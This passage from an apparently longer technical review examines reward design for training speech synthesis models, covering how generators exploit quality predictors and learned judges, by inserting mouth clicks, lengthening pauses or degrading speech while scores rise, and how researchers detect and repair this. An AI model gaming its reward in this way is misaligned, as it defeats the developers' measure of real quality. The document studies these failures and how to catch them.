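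There was no listening test, so nobody knows how the exploited clips sound. The attacks on SSL-MOS, at least, were mild, and UTMOS and DNSMOS scores hardly moved. An attack counted as a success if the score rose while some other measure fell, which is weaker evidence than listeners hearing damage. The 0.3-point threshold is the same for every predictor, so predictors with a wider spread of scores cross it more easily.

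Still, the order is probably not specific to this attack, because when Ochiai and colleagues edited recordings directly, NISQA scores also rose the most and UTMOS scores rose less than DNSMOS scores. The order doesn't match the metrics' accuracy, since UTMOS was the hardest to exploit but failed on YouTube speech, where DNSMOS did better. The 6% rate for UTMOS means only that one kind of search found little in a limited time. UTMOS is still not safe, since Huang and Toda could use gradients to badly degrade speech without lowering its UTMOS score.

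### Repairing a predictor

One way to fix a weakness that an attack exposes is to train the predictor on the successful attacks and test it again. Alavi and Williamson did this with SSL-MOS for three rounds, training it to score each plain codec copy above the attacked version. New attackers succeeded on 23% of clips before the first round and on 5%, 2% and 14% after the three rounds, respectively. Training the predictor with random changes of the same size, and no attacker, reduced the rate to 2%.

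The protection hardly extended beyond that codec. Attacks through a different codec succeeded on 13% to 16% of clips after the repair, up from 6.5% before it, and direct edits guided by gradients still worked nearly every time. A predictor trained on several kinds of attack resisted the second codec, but it scored plain codec copies almost a full point higher than the originals. Its average system-level correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.55 on 12 sets of ratings from outside its training data, but stayed above 0.91 on the familiar test set, so routine validation would not have revealed the loss.

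Repaired predictors looked somewhat safer as rewards. Training a speech enhancer on the repaired SSL-MOS lowered the enhancer's PESQ by 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the original predictor. But the ratio of speech to distortion dropped by about 6 decibels with either one, and the predictor trained with random changes did just as well as the repaired one. For now, choosing a less exploitable predictor appears to help more than repairing a bad one.

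### Why the reward can't also be the evidence

The reward is the easiest figure to report after training, but a rise in it is almost no evidence that the voice improved. Suppose a developer thinks training has an even chance of improving the voice. If the optimiser works, the reward will rise in 98% of cases where the voice improves and in 95% of cases where it doesn't. Seeing the reward rise then moves the developer's estimate from 50% to 51%. Now suppose a blind vote would favour the new voice 80% of the time if it is better and 10% of the time if it isn't. Winning that vote would move the estimate to 89%. The reward is informative mainly when it fails to rise, because then the training itself has gone wrong.

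The repaired predictor scored Alavi and Williamson's speech enhancer at 3.72 before reinforcement learning. It scored a version trained to exploit the original predictor at 2.77, so it appeared to detect the exploitation. But it scored a version trained on its own scores at 3.99, even though the ratio of speech to distortion had fallen about as far in both versions.

Developers therefore need measures they did not use in training. For word errors, Yu and Kang recommend reporting results from at least two recognisers from different families, with no shared training history. Developers can check the other terms in a reward in the same way, with a different speaker network and a different quality predictor. But quality predictors can miss the same flaws, as when NISQA and UTMOS scores both rose in the enhancer experiment, so a better second measure is one of another type, such as a comparison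 with a clean recording where one exists.

What matters is less how good the outside measure is in general than whether anyone has optimised for it. PESQ failed completely as a training target in the PESQetarian experiment. Yet when Huang and Toda asked 14 people to rate 80 clips from attacks on UTMOS, PESQ correlated with their ratings at 0.90 for single clips and 0.96 for the averages of each condition. The attacks hadn't used PESQ, so its errors had no reason to line up with them. (The test covered only attacks that lower the UTMOS score. For speech that sounds bad and keeps a high score, the evidence is PESQ and the researchers' own listening.)

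A held-out measure can also become unreliable even if it is never part of the reward. If a developer trains 20 versions with different weights and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score will be too high, on average by nearly two standard deviations of its measurement error if the versions are equally good. The final check should use a measure, or preferably a group of listeners, that was not used to choose the weights or the stopping point.

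### Listening after training

The most direct test is to play people readings from the trained model and the SFT model without telling them which is which. Both models should read the same new sentences in the same voice, and the readings should be played in random order, with none chosen for quality beforehand. Many projects skip listeners. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) reviewed 30 works on training audio models from preferences and found that 13 used subjective measures such as opinion scores or pairwise votes.

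Wins over commercial rivals, like those in Inworld's blind vote, can't replace this comparison, because they could result from earlier training. The main question should be about overall preference, with separate questions about accuracy and expression.

People's preference between the two versions will often be slight, and detecting a slight preference takes more votes than most studies collect. A developer needs about 190 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%, and about 780 for one of 55%. Fixing the question and the rule for success in advance also helps. Alavi and Williamson did this for their experiments, and one of their main predictions, that repair would make SSL-MOS harder to exploit, passed with the original baseline but failed with the corrected one. Without the written rule, it would have been tempting to report only the passing result.

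Having listeners compare the trained model with the SFT model shows whether the reward helped, but not which part of it did. To find that out, listeners have to compare models that differ only in their rewards, as they did for Berdoz and colleagues. If the reward combines three measures, a sensible set would be a model trained on the full reward, three models trained with a different measure left out, and the SFT model. Dividing 800 votes evenly among all ten pairs would give only 80 votes per pair. Using them only for the four pairs that include the full-reward model would give 200 per pair, enough to detect a 60% preference.

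Listeners should also hear samples from several points in the same training run. If they prefer the voice from step 500 to the voice from step 2,000, the developer can go back to the earlier model, even though its reward is lower.

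## Adding learned preferences to a hand-designed reward

Listeners can hear that a reading is flat without being able to write a formula for flatness. Some developers therefore use listening tests to help build the reward as well as check it, adding a model trained on people's choices between readings to the hand-designed reward.

Engineers still choose which systems and sentences the listeners hear, what question the listeners answer, what information about each clip the network receives, and how much the network's score counts. A network that receives no information about pitch can't learn to reward good intonation, however many comparisons people supply.

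### The quality ladder in Audio8-TTS

Audio8-TTS is a small voice-cloning model that Cai and colleagues trained in three stages. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on multilingual speech, then GRPO with a reward for correct words and a matching voice. In the third stage, they continued GRPO with that reward plus the score of a critic, a network that compares each reading with a recording of a person saying the same sentence in the same voice.

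To find out what listeners like, the team ran a private blind study of six open-source speech systems. In each comparison, both systems read the same sentence and imitated the same voice. The team turned the votes into an Elo-style ranking and placed the human recordings above all six systems, calling the result a quality ladder. They used clips from four of the systems to train the critic and kept the other two, Fish Audio S2 and Spark-TTS, for testing.

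The ladder ranks different systems, but GRPO needs a ranking of several readings by the same system. A critic could reproduce the ladder by recognising each system's acoustic traits and giving all of that system's clips the same score. That critic couldn't distinguish better from worse readings by Audio8-TTS.

Cai and colleagues therefore also damaged the clips in a controlled way. A program found the pauses in each clip and shortened them step by step until none were left, without changing the words or the pitch. During training, the critic incurs a penalty unless each shortening lowers the score by a set margin. It also incurs a penalty for ranking two systems against the ladder, though this becomes more lenient as the pauses shrink. Once the pauses are gone, a further penalty applies to any remaining difference between systems:

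penalty = sum over all pairs of systems of |score of one − score of the other|

This penalty is meant to stop the critic from recognising the generator. It is based on the assumption that, once pauses are removed, systems differ only in their acoustic traits, but their readings can still differ in stress and melody. The critic receives the pitch and loudness of both recordings, and the penalty probably reduces its use of some of that information. This part of the learned reward comes from an engineer's assumption about prosody rather than a listener's choice.

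On 5,600 new combinations of sentence and voice, the critic ranked the human recordings first and the four training systems in the same order as listeners did. Two systems not used in its training also scored about where the ladder placed them, so the critic had not just memorised the other four. These tests compare systems, so they don't show whether the critic ranks several readings by one model as listeners would.

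### Adding the critic to the reward

To combine the critic's score with the score for words and voice, the code scales each within the group and adds them with equal weights. It scales a score by dividing by its spread, or by 0.005 if the spread is smaller than that. For example, if the scores for words and voice have a spread of only 0.002, a reading one spread above the average gains 0.4 points instead of 1. Tiny differences, which may be noise, therefore count for less.

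A critic that marks down shortened pauses can also encourage a model to speak for longer, and neither recognition nor similarity would reliably prevent this. The team added a hand-written limit of 1.35 times the length of the human recording. Beyond the limit, the penalty is

ln(length of the reading / (1.35 × length of the human recording))

up to a maximum. If the person took 4 seconds, a reading of 5.4 seconds has no penalty, one of 6 seconds has a penalty of 0.11, and one of 8 seconds has 0.39. The code rescales these values within the group and adjusts their weight during training, aiming for 15% of readings to exceed the limit. On a fixed test set, the length of the speech stayed within 6% of its initial value.

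| | After SFT | After GRPO on words and voice | After GRPO with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, nine main languages | 5.41% | 5.01% | 4.86% |
| Speaker similarity, nine main languages | 0.639 | 0.643 | 0.661 |
| Error rate, thirteen other languages | 22.36% | 22.53% | 20.77% |
| Speaker similarity, thirteen other languages | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

The final stage used only Chinese and English prompts, yet it lowered errors and raised similarity in all thirteen other languages. Most of the gain in similarity came in this stage, even though similarity had been part of the reward from the start of GRPO. The critic may have helped, since it compares each reading with real speech by the same person.

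In a blind listening study, people rated the first two versions about equally and the version trained with the critic substantially higher. This fits the view that rewarding words and voice misses some of what listeners prefer, and that a learned reward can capture it. But the paper gives no Elo figures or vote counts, so readers can't judge how large or certain the lead is. The final version also trained for longer. Listeners would need to rate a version trained for the same additional steps on words and voice alone to separate the critic's effect from that of the extra training.

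### A judge trained on 99,000 pairs

*SpeechJudge* collected judgements on individual clips instead of a ranking of systems. Over two months, 69 annotators compared 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips, with an average of 2.49 judgements per pair. *SpeechJudge* estimates the market value of this work at about $70,000, or roughly 28 cents per judgement. Annotators fully agreed on only about half of the pairs.

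The team trained two reward models from the same audio language model. One is a standard Bradley–Terry model, which gives each clip a score. The other writes an analysis of both clips before scoring them. The team first trained this second model to imitate analyses by Gemini 2.5 Flash that agreed with the annotators. They then used GRPO to train it on the pairs Gemini had judged wrongly, with a reward of 1 for matching the annotators and −1 otherwise.

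The reasoning judge matched human preferences on 77.2% of test pairs, compared with 72.7% for the standard model. Most of its advantage came from expressive speech, where it scored 76.0% compared with 69.5%. Taking the majority verdict of ten attempts raised its overall accuracy to 79.4%. WER and DNSMOS were each 57.9% accurate. The annotators were unanimous on all 1,000 test pairs, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is probably lower.

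Choosing among readings by one model was much harder. The judge picked the best of 100 readings of each text, and listeners compared its choice with a random reading from the same 100. They preferred the judge's choice in 43.0% of comparisons and the random reading in 30.2%. Excluding ties, the judge's choice won 59% of the time, even though a reading picked from 100 and a random one should be easier to tell apart than the two clips in a typical pair. The readings may have been very alike, or the judge may be less reliable on them than on the test pairs.

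The team also used the judge to train a new speech model, with DPO instead of GRPO. People rated how natural each version sounded compared with the original model:

| Source of the preferences | Text read accurately | Change in naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84% | 0 |
| Existing pairs chosen for intelligibility | 87% | +0.18 ± 0.07 |
| SpeechJudge's human-labelled pairs | 91% | +0.16 ± 0.08 |
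| Existing pairs, relabelled by the judge | 91% | +0.21 ± 0.12 |
| New readings, scored by the judge during training | 90% | +0.25 ± 0.09 |

All four kinds of training helped. The judge produced the largest gain in naturalness, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the intelligibility pairs. Listeners thought the intelligibility pairs made the imitation of the speaker worse more often than better, but thought training on the judge's live scores made it better more often than worse.

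A learned judge can also perform poorly on another group's test. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSRM*, found that SpeechJudge was 57.2% accurate on their own pairs of clips, slightly below the 59.2% achieved by picking the clip with the lower WER. Their labels also reflected speaker similarity and accuracy, whereas SpeechJudge was trained on naturalness alone. Developers who use a judge as a reward have to check that it was trained to judge the qualities they want to reward.

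### GSRM and the judge that stopped judging

In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for spoken conversations on 31,000 expert ratings. The judge writes notes on the pitch, loudness and length of the vowels, then rates overall human-likeness and qualities such as intonation and pacing. On conversations from a system it wasn't trained on, its overall ratings correlated with people's at 0.465, compared with about 0.2 for the average score from UTMOSv2. When the researchers split the human raters into two groups, the groups' averages correlated with each other at 0.532. Leaving pitch out of the notes lowered the judge's correlation by more than 0.12, a larger drop than leaving out loudness or length.

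They then used the judge as a GRPO reward for a voice assistant. On 50 test prompts, listeners found the trained version more natural in 82% of comparisons and the original more natural in 12%. This is strong evidence that the training helped, but some of the improvement may have come from the wording, because the reward also favoured simple, conversational language and the two versions could answer in different words.

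People still chose the formula for the final reward, which gave all the judge's ratings equal weight. Raters had coded mispronunciation as 1 for present, 2 for absent and 3 for not sure. If the code averaged those numbers directly, a rating of "not sure" would have led to a higher reward than a rating of "absent".

In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues tried to train the judge itself by reinforcement learning. The reward was

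reward = −|human rating − predicted rating|

The judge began giving nearly the same score to every clip, and its correlation with human ratings fell to 0.012. A distance penalty encourages cautious answers. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 45% to a rating of 2, 30% to 3 and 25% to 4. Answering 3 has an average penalty of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for answering 2, even though 2 is more likely to be right. If the judge detects little difference in sound between clips, the safe answer is nearly the same for all of them.

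The researchers replaced the distance with a bell-shaped reward:

reward = e^(−(human rating − predicted rating)² / 2σ²)

With a small σ, only a nearly exact answer gets a high reward. If σ is 0.5, the uncertain judge's expected reward is 0.49 for answering 2 and 0.39 for answering 3, which favors committing to 2. The new formula prevented the collapse but taught the judge little about speech. The correlation rose to 0.270, compared with 0.249 for the same judge before reinforcement learning, while imitation training on the full set of examples reached 0.465.

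### Learning only the weights

Developers can also keep their own measures and let people's comparisons set the weights. Muslimani and colleagues built a training loss for this, called Soft-TAC, from the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's. The coefficient itself can't guide gradient training because it changes only when a pair switches order. Soft-TAC replaces this jump with a smooth curve:

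loss = 1 − average of tanh(α × gap)

The gap is the reward of the preferred item minus the reward of the other, and α controls how steep the curve is. When α is very large, each correctly ordered pair counts as 1 and each wrongly ordered pair as −1.

The usual loss for preference data, cross-entropy, comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. The two losses differ most on pairs that the reward gets badly wrong. This table shows how strongly one pair pushes the gap upward, with α = 1:

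| Gap | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

If an annotator mislabels an obvious pair, the mistake has a strong effect on training with cross-entropy but almost none with Soft-TAC. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very large α, such errors don't change the best solution as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. But an exploited reward can produce the same large negative gap as a mislabeled pair. If a quality predictor greatly overrates a click and people correctly reject it, their correction will also have little effect under Soft-TAC.

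In Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC learned the eight reward weights from the researcher's 148 comparisons. The resulting agents landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% when the weights were learned with cross-entropy, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly better than agents trained on weights that practitioners had tuned by hand without the coefficient, which landed on the pad in 20% of attempts.

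The result was clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers labelled the faster of two laps as preferred and learned a weight for progress along the track. The developers' default weight was 1.0. Cross-entropy lowered it to 0.5, while Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0, which cut the average lap time from 276.0 to 270.7 seconds. Under cross-entropy, the pairs that the reward misclassified had cancelled much of the effect of the other pairs.

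Soft-TAC could in principle set the weights for recognition, similarity and predicted quality from listeners' choices, and an engineer could still read the resulting formula. But none of these experiments involved speech. Soft-TAC can't add a missing measure, such as one for pitch, and the weights it learns may transfer poorly to new kinds of speech, as fitted weights did in *TTSDS2*.

### Two ways to repair a learned reward

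In *RRPO*, a model exploited a learned emotion reward by producing mouth clicks and harsh consonants. The training followed *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025), which passes gradients from the reward network directly into the generator. This makes training efficient but also lets the generator find the network's errors quickly.

Wang and colleagues made the emotion network harder to fool in three ways, using 10,000 labelled recordings of one Mandarin speaker:

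- Label smoothing made its training targets less certain. With five emotions, the labelled emotion counted as 92% likely and each of the others as 2%, instead of 100% and 0%.
- Mixing parts of two recordings, and blending their labels according to loudness and length, taught the network to change its answer gradually.
- Adversarial training nudged the network's internal representation in the direction that would most increase its error, then trained it to resist the nudge.

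Besides making the voice more natural, the repair raised listeners' average rating for emotion from 3.65 to 3.78. The network also became better at recognising emotions in other speech collections, including English ones. Better recognition is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how easily a new generator could exploit the network.

*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* used a different fix, retraining the reward on the generator's latest output. Healthcare professionals recorded Cantonese sentences as they would speak to older adults and again in a neutral style. A network learned to score the elder-directed recordings higher, and the reward was the harmonic mean of its score and a speech recogniser's pronunciation score.

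The professionals spoke slowly, and GRPO exaggerated this. Silence rose from 5.4 to 11.5 seconds per recording, and the average rating from eight older listeners fell from 3.55 after SFT to 2.70. The researchers then repeatedly added the generator's own readings to the reward network's training data, ranked below the professionals' recordings, and retrained both the network and the generator. After a further stage with new sentences, silence returned to 5.4 seconds and the rating reached 3.78. Eight listeners is a small sample, but the drop and the recovery are both large.

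Audio8-TTS and the elder-facing model carried much the same risk, that a learned reward could favour longer pauses. For Audio8-TTS, Cai and colleagues added one more rule to address this. The elder-facing study needed several more rounds of training, but its method doesn't require anyone to identify the fault and express it as a formula.

### Which kind of reward to use

A hand-designed reward is much cheaper to start with. Its parts usually exist already, and an 800-vote listening test to check the result would cost about $230 at SpeechJudge's rate per judgement. Collecting SpeechJudge's whole data set cost about 300 times as much. Developers can spend less by reusing a published judge, by training on a ranking of systems as Cai and colleagues did, or by using DPO on a few hundred pairs. The Korean call-centre study gives only weak evidence that a few hundred pairs are enough.

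Learned judges can also take a lot of compute to run. GSRM used a model with seven billion parameters to score four replies to each prompt many times, then averaged the results. The critic in Audio8-TTS is much smaller, with about three million trained parameters on top of a frozen network of 316 million, but it needs a human recording of every training sentence.

Hand-designed rewards are also easier to inspect. If the total rises, an engineer can see whether recognition, similarity or predicted quality caused it. Some learned judges write out their reasons, but those reasons may not have determined the score. GSRM, for example, learned from explanations that another language model wrote after its developers gave it the human ratings and told it to explain them. Other quirks of learned judges are visible only in tests. Li and colleagues found that their judge, VoiceJudge, changed its verdict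 on 7% of pairs when they swapped the order of the clips.

Both hand-designed and learned rewards can be exploited. Training has raised DNSMOS scores while listeners liked the result less, and heavy training on learned rewards for summaries has similarly raised the reward while people liked the summaries less. A hand-designed reward tends to fail by ignoring a quality altogether, which an engineer can sometimes predict by reading the formula. A learned reward's failures are harder to predict because they depend on which examples it was trained on. SpeechJudge, for example, still sometimes prefers clean but robotic speech to lively speech with slight noise, a mistake a developer might have hoped it would correct.

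A hand-designed reward may be enough for a model that still skips words or drifts from the right voice. Wang and colleagues used only a scaled sum of measures to improve two such models, as judged by listeners. *WavAlign* (2026) adds a reason not to rush to learned rewards. It found judgements of sound in spoken dialogue too unreliable to train on directly, especially when a weak model rarely produces a good example. It therefore uses preferences to improve the content of replies and imitation to preserve the voice.

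Fish Audio (2026) argues the opposite with Drama 3, a model for acted speech that it trained on one learned reward and no hand-written ones. Rewards based on word error rate or speaker similarity can penalize a laugh or a whisper even when the director asked for it. Leaving them out did not obviously make the speech less accurate, since Drama 3 had the lowest error rate of the systems compared in five languages. But it is also a very large model with extensive earlier training, so a smaller one might still need them.

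For ordinary reading aloud, it is probably better to use both a recogniser's score and people's comparisons. The recogniser can catch a missing word cheaply and fairly reliably, and the comparisons can cover qualities that nobody knows how to put into a formula. The combination helps only if each part detects the other's failures. In the elder-facing experiment, the recogniser's score was in the reward throughout, but the pauses still doubled in length, because a sentence full of long silences can contain all the right words.
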